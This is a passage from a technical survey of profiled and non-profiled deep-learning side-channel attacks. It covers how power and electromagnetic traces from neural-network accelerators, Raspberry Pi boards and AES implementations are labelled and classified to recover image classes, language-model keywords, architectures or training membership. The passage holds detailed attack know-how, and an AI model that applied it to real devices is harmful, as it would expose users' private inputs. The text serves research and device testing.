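The template attacker models what the traces of each class look like, $p(x\mid c)$, and then uses Bayes' rule to get from the trace to the class. An attack network models $P(c\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the trace, directly. It doesn't have to describe every way in which traces of dogs can vary, only the differences that help to tell them from cats. The network calculates a score $s_c$ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

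$$P_\theta(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the attack network.

The two methods are closely related. With a pooled covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Choudary and Kuhn simplify the template score to a weighted sum of the points in the trace, plus a constant:

$$s_c(x)=\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x-\tfrac12\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

In the one-point example, this gives 15 for "dog" and 14 for "cat", and the softmax function turns these scores into the same 73%. A network without hidden layers calculates its scores with a formula of the same form, but its weights come from training rather than from means and covariances. Hidden layers let the network combine points in non-linear ways, which the two-point example requires.

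Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label $c_i$ of each of the $N$ profiling traces:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(c_i\mid x_i)$$

A trace whose correct label gets a probability of 99% adds only 0.01 to the sum. At 73% it adds 0.31, and at 1% it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most. A network that gives ten equally common classes 10% each has a cross-entropy of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. If the value stays there during training, the network has learned nothing about the labels.

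Cagli, Dumas and Prouff, in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation against Jitter-Based Countermeasures* (2017), interpret minimising the cross-entropy both as making the correct labels as probable as possible and as bringing the network's predicted distribution as close as possible to the true one. Training starts with random weights. For each small batch of traces, the training program calculates the cross-entropy and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program goes through the whole profiling set many times.

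In the two-point network, let the score be $h_1+h_2-1$ for class A and 0 for class B. The network then classifies all four traces correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 73% each time. Multiplying the score for A by three raises this to 95% and lowers the cross-entropy from 0.31 to 0.05 without changing any classification. Training therefore keeps increasing the network's confidence even after it classifies every profiling trace correctly. On noisy data, a large network can become more confident by memorising individual traces, which doesn't help it classify new ones. To detect this overfitting, Cagli and colleagues monitor the accuracy on a validation set that they don't use to update the weights, and use a third set for the final test.

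### What templates still do better

An attacker who replaces the template with a neural network gives up an explicit description of the signal and its noise. A template's class averages show where in the trace the classes differ, and its covariance matrix lets the attacker estimate the error rate in advance, like the 16% above. The weights of a trained network don't provide this information, and the attacker needs additional tools to find which parts of the trace influence the network's output.

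A template can also show that a trace fits none of the classes. If the reading in the one-point example were 40, it would be 13 standard deviations from the average for "cat" and even further from "dog", so the attacker could tell that it fits neither. But softmax only compares the two scores, so it would give "cat" a probability of almost 100%. An attack network trained on traces from photographs of dogs and cats may be just as confident about a trace from a photograph of a horse.

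Networks also tend to need more data and preparation. The one-point template has only two averages and a variance to estimate, while even a modest network has thousands of weights. The attacker also has to choose the number, type and size of the network's layers, and settings such as the batch size. Wu and colleagues describe this tuning as the drawback of deep learning, which makes it less important to select points by hand.

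Templates remain the better choice when the attacker has well-aligned traces, knows roughly when the device handles the secret, and wants to distinguish specific values rather than broad categories. They are also fast. With the pooled covariance matrix and the simplified score, Choudary and Kuhn reduced one evaluation from 3.5 days to 30 minutes. Someone testing a device for attribute leakage can run templates on shortened traces as a baseline, to check whether the network detects any leakage that templates miss.

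Templates and trained networks can both fail to carry over from one device to another. In a separate paper, Choudary and Kuhn list this as one of the practical obstacles to using templates. A network is at risk because it can learn peculiarities of the device it was trained on along with the leakage.

### From hand-picked points to raw traces

Researchers attacking ciphers first tried simpler machine learning methods, including support vector machines and random forests. Wu and colleagues say the shift to deep learning began with a 2016 paper by Maghrebi and colleagues. By 2023 they counted more than 200 papers on profiled deep learning attacks.

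These attacks normally use a different kind of label from ScaAR, the attack by Liu and colleagues. According to *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024), the label is often the output of the S-box, a fixed substitution table in the AES cipher. The chip combines a byte of the message with a byte of the key and looks up the result in this table. An attacker who knows the message and can read the output from the trace can work out the key byte. This label describes one intermediate value, whereas a ScaAR label such as "dog" doesn't correspond to any single number inside the victim network.

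Someone attacking a cipher can also add up the log-probabilities from many traces that share a key, so a network that is only slightly better than chance may still reveal the key given enough traces. When the attacker has only one trace per photograph, single-trace accuracy matters much more.

Alignment was one of the first problems that researchers tackled with deep learning. Some manufacturers make a chip's clock unstable, which is known as jitter, or insert random delays so that the same operation happens at a different time in each trace. Attackers usually realigned the traces and then selected points. Cagli and colleagues skipped both steps and used a convolutional network. Such a network slides the same small filters along the whole trace, and its pooling layers keep only a summary of each short stretch, such as the highest value, so it can recognise a pattern that arrives slightly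 early or late. Cagli and colleagues also added shifted and distorted copies of their traces to the training data, which made the alignment worse but improved the results. The approach worked against random delays in software and against jitter in a modern secure chip.

Later studies often compared their networks on ASCAD, a public collection of electromagnetic traces from an 8-bit microcontroller running AES. The software protects the cipher with masking, which combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number called the mask. The chip handles the mask and the masked value, but not the original. Each looks random alone, but together they reveal the sensitive value, much as in the two-point example.

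Most networks trained on ASCAD were given only a preselected window of 700 or 1,400 samples, although the raw traces can have 250,000. In *Pay Attention to Raw Traces* (2021), Lu, Zhang and colleagues argue that finding this window is the hardest part of a realistic attack on a masked device. An attacker who doesn't know the masks can't find the right points by comparing averages and has to try pairs of points instead. A trace with 100,000 points contains about 5 billion pairs.

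Lu and colleagues trained a network directly on the long traces. Its first layers condense short stretches of the trace, a recurrent layer combines them in order, and an attention mechanism gives more weight to the most informative parts. On ASCAD and another public collection, the network handled more than 100,000 samples per trace and needed fewer attack traces than networks trained on the shortened versions. Lu and colleagues still cut the traces by hand in one dataset, using only the first 300,000 of more than 1.6 million samples per trace to save time.

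This work shows that a network can find leaking moments in a long trace on its own, at least when each label stands for an exact value inside a cipher. ScaAR's task is harder because its traces can be a hundred times longer and each label covers many different calculations.

### Deep learning without a profiling device

Deep learning can also be used without profiling. In *Non-Profiled Deep Learning-based Side-Channel attacks with Sensitivity Analysis* (2019), Timon attacked devices with an unknown, fixed key, using only traces from the target and the messages it encrypted. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker predicts one bit of the S-box output for every message, then trains a new network on the traces with those predictions as labels. With the correct guess, the labels match what the chip computed, so training should go better than with the other 255. The attacker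 ranks the guesses by how well training went, much as a correlation attack ranks them by correlation coefficient.

The attacker can't use the complete S-box output as the label, because a wrong key guess would only swap the names of the 256 classes, and the network would learn them equally well. Wu and colleagues use this fact to train one network instead of 256. When the key is fixed, each value of a message byte leads to exactly one S-box output, so they label the traces with the message byte itself. They report results at least three times better than earlier non-profiled methods.

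Wu and colleagues distinguish profiled from non-profiled attacks by how the attacker labels the traces. A profiled attacker uses secret information from a device they control, while a non-profiled attacker labels the traces without it. Timon's non-profiled method needs many traces in which one fixed secret is combined with known, changing data. It is therefore better suited to recovering a victim network's weights than a user's photograph, provided that the attacker knows the network's inputs.

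Profiled deep learning attacks can also target a network's design. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that recovering an architecture this way requires an open device to supply the correct labels. The table compares correlation and template attacks with Liu and colleagues' use of DLSCA to recover an attribute.

| | Correlation attack | Template attack | DLSCA |
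|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge required | Leakage model, order of the arithmetic, and either the inputs or the weights | Access to an identical device, and roughly when it handles the secret | Access to a similar device, and which categories to expect |
| Labels | None; predictions for each guess | The exact secret value in each profiling trace | One attribute label per profiling trace |
| Alignment | Precise | Precise | Some misalignment is tolerable |
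| Profiling traces | None | About 1,000 per class, and more than the number of time points for a separate covariance matrix | About 9,000 to 12,000 in total in the tests by Liu and colleagues |
| Attack traces | From 1,000 per weight on a microcontroller to millions on a GPU; one for an input that meets many known weights | One or a few | One |
| Output | Ranking of candidate values | Likelihood of the trace under each class | Probability of each label |
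| Typical failure | Wrong leakage model, tied candidates, or interference from parallel units | Too many points for the available traces, or classes with the same mean and covariance | Overfitting, or a confident answer for an input outside the trained categories |

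## Building the labelled set of traces

Every profiling trace needs a label, and the attack network can only learn to predict what the labels describe. In attacks on ciphers, the label is an intermediate value. Bhasin, Boyapally and Jap, in *Reality Check on Side-Channels*, attacked the AES cipher on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer with a full operating system. During profiling the attacker knows both the message $p$ and the key $k$, so they can label each trace with a value $C(p,k)$ that the cipher computes from them. On the target the key is secret. The attacker calculates the label that each candidate key would imply, and adds up the attack network's log-probabilities for those labels over $N$ traces:

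$$s(k)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta\big(C(p_i,k)\mid x_i\big)$$

The attacker takes the candidate with the highest score as the answer. Bhasin and colleagues needed about 6,000 to 93,000 traces to recover one byte of the key, and they needed the most when the software was protected by masking.

The sum works because every trace involves the same key and a formula connects each guess to a label. With attribute labels there is no shared key and no such formula, but the labels are easy to obtain because the attacker only has to know which picture they fed in.

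### Why a category can be enough

Liu and colleagues defend attribute labels by arguing that, unlike a partly recovered key, a leaked diagnosis can harm a patient even if the rest of the medical record stays secret. They apply the same argument to conversations with a language model, where a few sensitive words may be the most private part.

The attribute is also a tiny part of the data. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes about 3.3 bits, while a 224×224 greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel has about 400,000. Recovering only the attribute is much easier than recovering the image, but it leaves out nearly everything in the picture.

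The attacker must decide in advance what to look for. If they keep the profiling inputs, they can later switch to a different target by relabelling the old traces and training a new attack network, without recording anything again. The new target must still be something that the profiling inputs contained.

With a closed set of labels, the attack network must also assign one of them to every trace. For example, the network that Alhalawani and colleagues trained on 50 keywords still made confident predictions when given medical words outside its list. An attacker can add a label for "anything else", but the network will only learn the kinds of other input that the attacker recorded.

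Accuracy measured on equally common classes can be misleading when the attribute is rare. Suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease, and an attack network gives the correct answer for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it. It flags 9 of the 10 ill patients but also 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of the 108 flagged patients, or about 8%, are ill. In an experiment with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the same network would have 90% accuracy. Even with so many false positives, the attack can harm people, including those the attacker wrongly believes to be ill.

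Liu and colleagues labelled their images with handwritten digits and everyday categories such as "dog", and didn't test a medical attribute. Two scans that differ only in a small tumour may produce far more similar traces than images of a dog and a lorry, so it is still an assumption that traces can reveal diagnoses as well as object classes.

### The true class and the victim's answer

A trace can have two class labels, which differ when the victim network misclassifies the picture. The input label is what the picture shows, and the output label is the class the network predicts. If the network classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, the input label is "cat" and the output label is "dog". The attacker can collect output labels without knowing what the pictures show, but has to see the network's predictions during profiling, which Liu and colleagues treat as an additional assumption.

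How often the input and output labels differ depends on the victim network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the image network ResNet18 classified 94.1% of images correctly, so its input and output labels were nearly identical. A simple five-layer network classified only 54.3% correctly. On the FPGA, the attack network predicted ResNet18's input labels with 89.4% accuracy and its output labels with 92.7%. For the five-layer network, the figures were 54.7% and 41.0%.

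Input and output labels both work, but the results don't settle whether the traces leak more about the input or the output. Output accuracy was higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the traces leak more about the output, because output accuracy was higher in several cases, but the gaps are small compared with the variation between experiments. For one network on handwritten digits, output accuracy was 83.5% and input accuracy was 80.0%, but another experiment with the same device, network and dataset gave an input accuracy of 84.4%.

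If a trace revealed only the victim network's answer, an attack network could hardly name the true class more often than the victim does. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the attack network named the true class of 96.3% of the pictures, while the victim named it for only 72.4%, so the attack must have used something other than the answer. The victim's early layers may leak details that its later layers do not use. The gap could also come from something unrelated to the pictures, such as the order of recording.

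### Many inputs or one repeated computation

In ScaAR, the label "dog" covers about 1,000 different photographs, and the device processed each of them once. A label can also stand for a single computation that the device repeats. For each label in their keyword study, Alhalawani and colleagues used one fixed prompt with one word inserted and recorded the device processing it 2,415 times.

This changes what a test on held-out traces shows. If each photograph is run only once, every test trace comes from a picture outside the training set, and a correct prediction depends on something that pictures of dogs have in common. If each label is a single computation run many times, the test traces come from the same computations as the training traces. High accuracy then shows that the signal distinguishes those particular computations, which is a weaker result unless the target chooses from the same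 short list.

Recording ten traces per photograph quickly enlarges a profiling set. But if traces from the same photograph appear in both the training and test sets, the results can be misleading, because the attack network can recognise the photograph instead of the class. All traces from one input have to stay on the same side of the split.

### Labels for layers and for training data

Labels can describe the network's layers instead of the content of the input picture. In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) recorded power traces from energy readings that a processor makes available to software 1,000 times a second, and labelled every sampling point with the type of layer running. They profiled thousands of network designs and then recovered the layer sequences of unknown ones from single traces with 99.75% accuracy, measured by the number of corrections needed to turn the predicted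 sequence into the real one.

An earlier attack, *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), used the same kind of label on magnetic signals from a graphics processor's power cable. It found that the signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the data but not on the specific values, so a recording can be very good for predicting architecture labels but useless for predicting attribute labels.

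The label can also record whether the input was in the victim network's training set. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, labelled power traces from two microcontrollers this way. Their attack ranked a random training image above a random other image with a probability between 0.58 and 0.91, where guessing gives 0.5. They averaged five runs per input and kept only the last part of each inference, so the traces weren't raw. The attacker must also know the network's architecture and the true class of the input.

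### What "implementation-agnostic" covers

Liu and colleagues call ScaAR "implementation-agnostic", meaning that the attacker doesn't need to know how the hardware or software works. Their experiments support this. They attacked the FPGA accelerator without reconstructing its confidential design, choosing a leakage model or extracting any weights. The same procedure also worked on an ordinary processor.

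The procedure carries over to a new target, but the trained attack network may not. Liu and colleagues collected traces and trained an attack network for each target they attacked. An attacker needs a similar device running the same victim network, and must profile again when the device or the victim network changes.

The attack network learns from the timing of the victim network's operations, which the layers determine, and from the intermediate values, which the weights determine. Liu and colleagues also profiled a small network before it had been trained, when its weights were still random, and found that the attack network could no longer predict the class. If the leakage depends this strongly on the weights, an update that replaces them may make an old attack network useless, even if the architecture stays the same. An attacker who can install the update on their own device would then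 need about a day for new profiling, while one who can't install it could no longer carry out the attack.

It is less clear how similar the profiling device must be to the target. Gao and colleagues assume a machine of the same model. Maia and colleagues could recover some information by profiling a related graphics processor, but got the best results on the victim's own platform. Both attacks recover the network's architecture, which has a much coarser effect on the signal than the content of a photograph does.

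In a partial exception, Sanjaya and Mishra recorded their profiling traces from four networks of their own rather than from the victim network. These had the victim's architecture but different training data, and therefore different weights. The attack still worked on the victim. Their label reflects how well a network handles an input, which different networks may leak in similar ways. Liu and colleagues didn't try this with class labels, so predicting those might also work on a network with different weights.

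Anyone testing a product should record the exact versions of the device, the software and the victim network along with the traces, because a test of one version may not apply to the next.

### Recording one trace per input

ScaAR uses a single, unaveraged trace per image, which matches what an attacker gets from a user's photograph. Sanjaya and Mishra could average five runs because an attacker testing whether a picture was in the training set already has the picture and can submit it as often as they like.

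A signal called the trigger tells the oscilloscope when to start recording. On the FPGA, Liu and colleagues used the accelerator's own emissions as the trigger, which stood out clearly enough that they didn't have to modify the design. On the Raspberry Pi, they used a signal from one of the board's output pins. Alhalawani and colleagues wrote their own program to run the language model, with triggers around the calculation that interested them. They cut the traces using these triggers, which they say a real attacker wouldn't have.

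Even a trigger from the target's own program can be unreliable. An operating system constantly switches between tasks, so the same operation takes a different amount of time on each run. Bhasin and colleagues marked the start and end of a single table lookup in AES. In a window of 2,000 samples, the end usually fell between samples 800 and 1,400, but sometimes outside this range. They fixed the start of the trigger and, in their experiments on this operation, kept only the traces in which the lookup took close to the most common time. These made up between 8% and 19% of the recordings.

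Correlation attacks on 300,000 of the selected traces still failed, while attack networks recovered the key byte. Bhasin and colleagues had also shortened the selected traces to fewer than 1,000 samples, so the networks were not given raw traces. When they used 2,000 samples without selecting time points, only one of the 100 network designs they tried succeeded.

The trigger determines where a trace starts, and the sampling rate determines how much detail it contains. With sampling rate $R$ and clock speed $f$, the oscilloscope takes $R/f$ samples per clock cycle:

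| Target | Clock speed | Samples per second | Samples per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA accelerator (Liu and colleagues) | 100 MHz | 2.5 billion | 25 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (Liu and colleagues) | 300 MHz | 2.5 billion | about 8 |
| Raspberry Pi 3 (Liu and colleagues) | 600 MHz | 2.5 billion | about 4 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 (Alhalawani and colleagues) | 1,500 MHz | about 0.5 billion | about one every three cycles |

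Liu and colleagues ran their Raspberry Pi boards at reduced clock speeds, which also makes the traces longer. At sampling rate $R$ and clock speed $f$, an inference that takes $n$ clock cycles produces $nR/f$ samples, so halving the clock speed doubles both the samples per cycle and the length of the trace. The oscilloscope's memory couldn't hold the complete trace. A recording that stops early misses the last layers, which matters most when the labels are the network's outputs, because those layers produce them.

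The last row suggests that an attribute attack doesn't need several samples per cycle. The rate comes from the 11.25 million samples that Alhalawani and colleagues recorded in 22.5 milliseconds. At one sample every three cycles, the traces couldn't show individual cycles, but they contained enough information to tell the keywords apart. A calculation that lasts millions of cycles can leave a slow pattern in the signal that an attack network can use, whereas a correlation attack on a single partial sum has no such pattern available.

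### What a real attacker would lack

Some laboratory aids are harmless during profiling, because the attacker owns the profiling device and can install any program on it. They can cause problems in the attack phase, however. If the profiling traces all come from a device with an exact trigger and a fixed clock speed, the attack network has not been trained to handle a target that has neither.

| Laboratory aid | Its benefit | Situation on a real target |
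|---|---|---|
| Trigger from the target's program | Every trace starts at the same operation | The attacker must find the start in the signal |
| Fixed or reduced clock speed | Traces have a similar length and more samples per cycle | The speed may be higher and change with the workload |
| One inference at a time | No other inference adds to the signal | Several tasks may run in parallel |
| Repeated runs of one input | Averaging reduces noise | A user's input normally runs once |
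| Removing the chip's metal cover | Better access to the signal | The attacker may have to measure through the casing |

The trigger is probably the easiest of these to replace. Sanjaya and Mishra made a short template of the signal at the end of an inference, searched for it in each trace and used the match to extract the part they needed. Alhalawani and colleagues suggest using a similar search on traces from language models, and more specialised equipment to handle a changing clock speed, but they didn't test either.

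Bhasin and colleagues removed the metal cover from the processor after their first attempts failed. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed can't do this to someone else's device, and a manufacturer can learn little about a closed device from the accuracy published for an opened one.

### Mixing the classes during recording

A recording session can last for more than a day, during which the device warms up, the probe may shift slightly, and background programs start and stop. If an experimenter records the traces for all the dog pictures on the first day and all the cat pictures on the second, the attack network can predict the labels from differences between the days, such as the chip's temperature, without using anything about the pictures. It will also score well on the test traces, because they come from the same two days.

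To prevent this, the experimenter has to shuffle the inputs before recording. Sanjaya and Mishra randomised the order of training images and other images for this reason. A slightly stricter method is to record in small blocks that each contain one input from every class, in random order, so that slow changes affect all classes almost equally.

Shuffling the finished traces before splitting them into training and test sets doesn't help. Both sets then contain traces from both days, but every dog trace still comes from the first day. Liu and colleagues don't mention the order of the images when they describe how they collected their traces, so a reader can't rule out this explanation from the description alone.

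Other constant features of a recording can become linked to the labels in the same way. Bhasin and colleagues tested profiling sets with one fixed key and others with random keys, because an attack network that always trains on the same key may learn something about that key instead of the intermediate values. With attribute labels, if all the dog pictures come from one collection and all the cat pictures from another, the attack network may learn to recognise the collection from the pictures' file format, brightness or size.

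### Testing for differences before training

Before training an attack network, it is worth checking whether the classes differ at all. The usual method is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA), which compares two groups of traces at every sample using Welch's t-test:

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}-\bar{y}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_x^2}{n_x}+\dfrac{s_y^2}{n_y}}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages of the two groups at that sample, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of traces. The numerator is the difference between the averages, and the denominator is the typical size of that difference if it is due to chance alone. By convention, $t$ above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a sign of leakage.

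Tests of ciphers usually compare traces of one fixed input with traces of random inputs. For attribute labels, Liu and colleagues compared traces of one class with traces of the others, and Alhalawani and colleagues compared traces of one keyword with traces of the other 49.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 traces of dogs and 9,000 of other things, and the values at one sample have a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The denominator of $t$ is $\sqrt{4/1000+4/9000}$, or about 0.067, so $t$ reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only 0.3, which is 0.15 standard deviations. If dogs and other things were equally common, an attacker guessing from this one sample whether a single trace came from a dog would be right about 53% of the time.

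The test can detect such a small difference because it averages thousands of traces. The attacker has only one, so an attack network has to combine many samples. With 100 samples of this kind, each with independent noise, the accuracy would rise to about 77%. The size of $t$ is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy to expect. It also grows with the number of traces, so with enough of them even a negligible difference gives a $t$ above 4.5.

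### The false alarms in a long trace

If two groups don't differ and the test has plenty of traces, $t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the probability that it falls outside ±4.5 is about 6.8 in a million. Bhasin and colleagues express this as 99.999% confidence that the leakage is real, which reasonably describes the false-alarm rate at one sample chosen in advance.

A tester who examines every sample of a long trace gets many more chances of a false alarm. The traces in the keyword study have 11.25 million samples, so the expected number of crossings without any leakage is

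$$11{,}250{,}000 \times 6.8\times10^{-6} \approx 76$$

Alhalawani and colleagues count a set of measurements as leaking if $t$ crosses the threshold "at any sample". In traces this long, $t$ would nearly always cross it somewhere, even if the labels were meaningless, so a single crossing doesn't show that the measurements leak. Their own finding doesn't depend on a single crossing, because they report that the values exceed the threshold consistently.

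The simplest correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of samples $M$. If the tester accepts a probability $\alpha$ of any false alarm in the whole trace, the threshold $c$ has to satisfy

$$M\cdot 2\,\big(1-\Phi(c)\big)=\alpha$$

where $\Phi(c)$ is the probability that a value from the bell curve lies below $c$. To keep the original confidence of 99.999% for the whole trace, the tester sets $\alpha$ to 1 in 100,000. With 11.25 million samples, the false-alarm rate per sample must then fall to about 9 in 10 trillion, which gives a threshold of about 7.1. A tester who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can use 5.9.

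| Samples per trace | Expected chance crossings of ±4.5 | Threshold for a 5% chance of any false alarm | Threshold for a 1 in 100,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.005 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1 million | 7 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 11.25 million | 76 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The first row uses the length of the shortened traces in the ASCAD collection, for which 4.5 is a sensible threshold. That threshold stops being sensible only when testers apply it to raw traces thousands of times longer.

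The threshold rises slowly because the tails of a bell curve are thin. Testing each of 50 classes against the rest multiplies the number of comparisons by 50, but raises the strictest threshold only from 7.1 to 7.7. The correction is also cautious, because neighbouring samples often have similar noise. Chance crossings therefore tend to cluster, and the real probability of at least one false alarm is lower than the formula gives.

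A tester who can record a second set of traces can make the check more convincing by looking for samples that cross ±4.5 in both sets. The probability that a given sample does so by chance is about (6.8 × 10⁻⁶)². Over 11.25 million samples, the expected number of chance crossings is therefore 0.0005, compared with 76 for a single set. The two sets must be well aligned, so that a given sample corresponds to the same operation in both.

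### When a real difference has the wrong cause

A higher threshold protects only against chance differences. Suppose an experimenter records traces for 5,000 pictures of dogs and then 5,000 of cats, while the signal drifts steadily upward by a total of a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. The average for cats ends up a tenth of a standard deviation above the average for dogs, and $t$ is about 5 at every sample. With four times as many traces and the same total drift, $t$ would be about 10 and pass any of the thresholds above. The drift creates a real difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the pictures.

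Bhasin and colleagues expected no large values of $t$ while the processor was waiting before and after the cipher ran, but the values there were higher than during the encryption. They attributed this to the operating system's background activity. Because the timing of the operation also varied so much, they concluded that the threshold crossings in their first test didn't come from the data in the cipher. After they selected better traces, the values during encryption also crossed the threshold, but the correlation attack still couldn't recover the key.

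The parts of a trace recorded while the victim network isn't running are a useful control. If $t$ crosses the threshold there, something other than the inference differs between the groups. The tester can also compare the first and second halves of a session, using traces of only one class. Since the label is the same throughout, a crossing reveals drift.

A negative result doesn't prove safety either. The t-test compares averages one sample at a time, so it can't distinguish classes that differ only in how two samples vary together, as in the two-point example for template attacks. Like a template attack, it can also miss leakage in badly aligned traces. An attack network may use both kinds of leakage, so a tester who finds no crossings should still train one.

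## Training a classifier on long raw traces

An attack network has to turn a trace of up to tens of millions of samples into one score per label. Liu and colleagues did this with a small convolutional network that worked directly on raw traces. Alhalawani and colleagues tried one-dimensional networks, including convolutional ones, on raw traces of a language model, but the results were only slightly better than guessing. They reached 97.2% accuracy after converting the same traces into images of frequency over time.

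### From samples to class scores

Each filter of a convolutional network is a short list of weights. At every position along the trace, it multiplies the samples beneath it by these weights and adds up the products. If a filter has $F$ weights and moves $S$ samples at a time (its stride), the output of filter $k$ at position $t$ is

$$h_k(t)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{j=0}^{F-1}w_{k,j}\,x_{tS+j}\Big)$$

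Here $x$ is the trace and $b_k$ is a constant. The output is large where the trace resembles the filter's weights. A trace of $T$ samples gives $\lfloor (T-F)/S\rfloor+1$ positions.

A pooling layer then condenses each short run of outputs into one value. The filters in the next convolution layer take the outputs of all the previous layer's filters as input, so they can respond to combinations of patterns over a longer stretch of the trace. After several rounds of convolution and pooling, the final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of all the remaining values, with separate weights for each class. Training adjusts all the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy.

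The following table takes a trace of one million samples through a small example network with ten labels.

| Layer | Output for one trace | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filters of 50 samples, stride 10 | 99,996 positions × 16 filters | 816 |
| Pooling over 4 positions | 24,999 × 16 | 0 |
| 32 filters of 10 positions, stride 2 | 12,495 × 32 | 5,152 |
| Pooling over 4 positions | 3,123 × 32 | 0 |
| Class scores | 10 | 999,370 |

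The filters have fewer than 6,000 weights in total, regardless of trace length. The final layer has almost a million, and would have 11.2 million for a trace of 11.25 million samples. A network with that many weights can easily memorise a profiling set of only a few thousand traces.

Memory is the other limit, because the training program has to keep the outputs of every layer to calculate how each weight should change. For a trace of 11.25 million samples, the first layer of the example produces 18 million values, or 72 megabytes. With a stride of 1 instead of 10, it would produce 720 megabytes, and a batch of 32 traces would need 23 gigabytes for this layer alone. Liu and colleagues name GPU memory as one of the limits on their method.

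Large strides save memory but can blur the signal because, as Lu and colleagues noticed, a clock cycle rarely lasts a whole number of samples. On the Raspberry Pi 5 that Liu and colleagues measured, a cycle lasts about 8.3 samples. A filter that moves 8 samples at a time falls another third of a sample behind the clock at each step, so after 12 steps it is about half a cycle behind. The same operation then looks different from one position to the next, but the filter uses the same weights at every position. Lu and colleagues therefore gave each position its own weights when their traces were aligned, and used ordinary convolution when they were misaligned.

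### How pooling absorbs a shift

Suppose a filter's outputs at eight positions are 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each group of four, which gives 7 and 1. If the pattern arrives one position late, the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 7, 0, 0, 1, 0, and pooling still gives 7 and 1. If it arrives two positions late, the 7 moves into the second group and the result is 0 and 7. Pooling therefore hides small shifts only if they don't move a high value into the next group.

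Each additional layer summarises wider groups of samples. In the example network, a value after the second pooling layer summarises a few hundred samples. A shift of 20 samples may hardly matter, but a shift of 10,000 moves every pattern to a different input of the final layer, where each weight applies to a fixed position.

Global average pooling avoids this by averaging each filter's outputs over the entire trace, so a pattern's position no longer matters. However, it dilutes short leaks. If the secret affects one of the 3,123 positions in the example and the noise at each position is independent, the signal-to-noise ratio after averaging is about 56 times lower than at that position. Convolutional networks with global average pooling failed in Lu and colleagues' tests on two collections with traces of 47,000 and 100,000 samples. Zhou and Standaert used it successfully in *Deep Learning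 Mitigates but Does Not Annihilate the Need of Aligned Traces*, but on traces of at most 3,000 samples.

An attacker can also train the network on shifted copies of the profiling traces. Lu and colleagues delayed the traces in the ASCAD collection by up to 100 samples and added random shifts during training. Their network then needed about 20 traces to recover a key byte, compared with 8 with aligned traces.

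Zhou and Standaert tested how much alignment still helps when the attacker uses deep learning. They attacked a protected AES circuit in a secure microcontroller and aligned the electromagnetic traces in stages by searching each one for a reference pattern.

| Alignment | Samples per trace | Attack traces needed for a key byte |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 634 | about 750 |
| One step missing | 744 | about 16,300 |
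| Rough | 11,598 | no success |

The middle result also took more profiling traces and tuning. On the roughly aligned traces, each training run lasted about a week instead of four hours, and several weeks of trying different settings didn't help. Those traces were also much longer, so misalignment alone doesn't explain the failure. Zhou and Standaert accept that unlimited profiling data might make alignment unnecessary. An attacker who gets only one trace per photograph can't compensate for poor alignment by collecting thousands more of the same photograph, but recovering a broad image category may depend less on exact timing than recovering a key byte does.

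### ScaAR's network

The main attack network in ScaAR has four one-dimensional convolutional layers, and Liu and colleagues cite a speaker-recognition network for the design. They don't report the filter sizes, strides or pooling. They set aside roughly 9,000 traces for profiling in each of the smaller datasets and used some of those for validation.

One experiment tested how many traces the attack needs, using the small image network LeNet5 on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. With 5,000 profiling traces, attack accuracy reached about 70%, compared with 10% for guessing. Nearly doubling the number of traces, to the full set, raised accuracy only to 74.5%.

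They also shifted the test traces by a random amount, up to a fixed share of their length, and filled the gap with zeros. Accuracy fell noticeably, but the network remained mostly effective. At a ratio of 0.1, a trace of 10 million samples can shift by up to a million samples, far more than the pooling in the example network could absorb. ScaAR's network may tolerate such shifts because it summarises its features over the whole trace, as the cited speaker-recognition network does over a whole recording.

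The test moves the whole trace at once, so it doesn't cover misalignment in which an operating system or an unstable clock stretches only some parts of a trace. Zeros are also easier to recognise than the unrelated activity that a late or early trigger would record.

### Transformers

A transformer splits its input into pieces and calculates how relevant each piece is to every other piece. This suits leakage spread over distant moments, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of pieces. According to the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), TransNet, an early transformer for side-channel traces, tolerated misalignment but scaled badly to long traces.

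Liu and colleagues tried two transformers on their traces. One was GPAM, which *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) introduced for attacks on ciphers. GPAM groups neighbouring samples into patches, and took between 1 and 150 hours to train, depending on the target. The other was a vision transformer, an image model that they adapted to one dimension. Neither did better than the four-layer convolutional network. Liu and colleagues suspect that transformers need more data than they had, but didn't test this.

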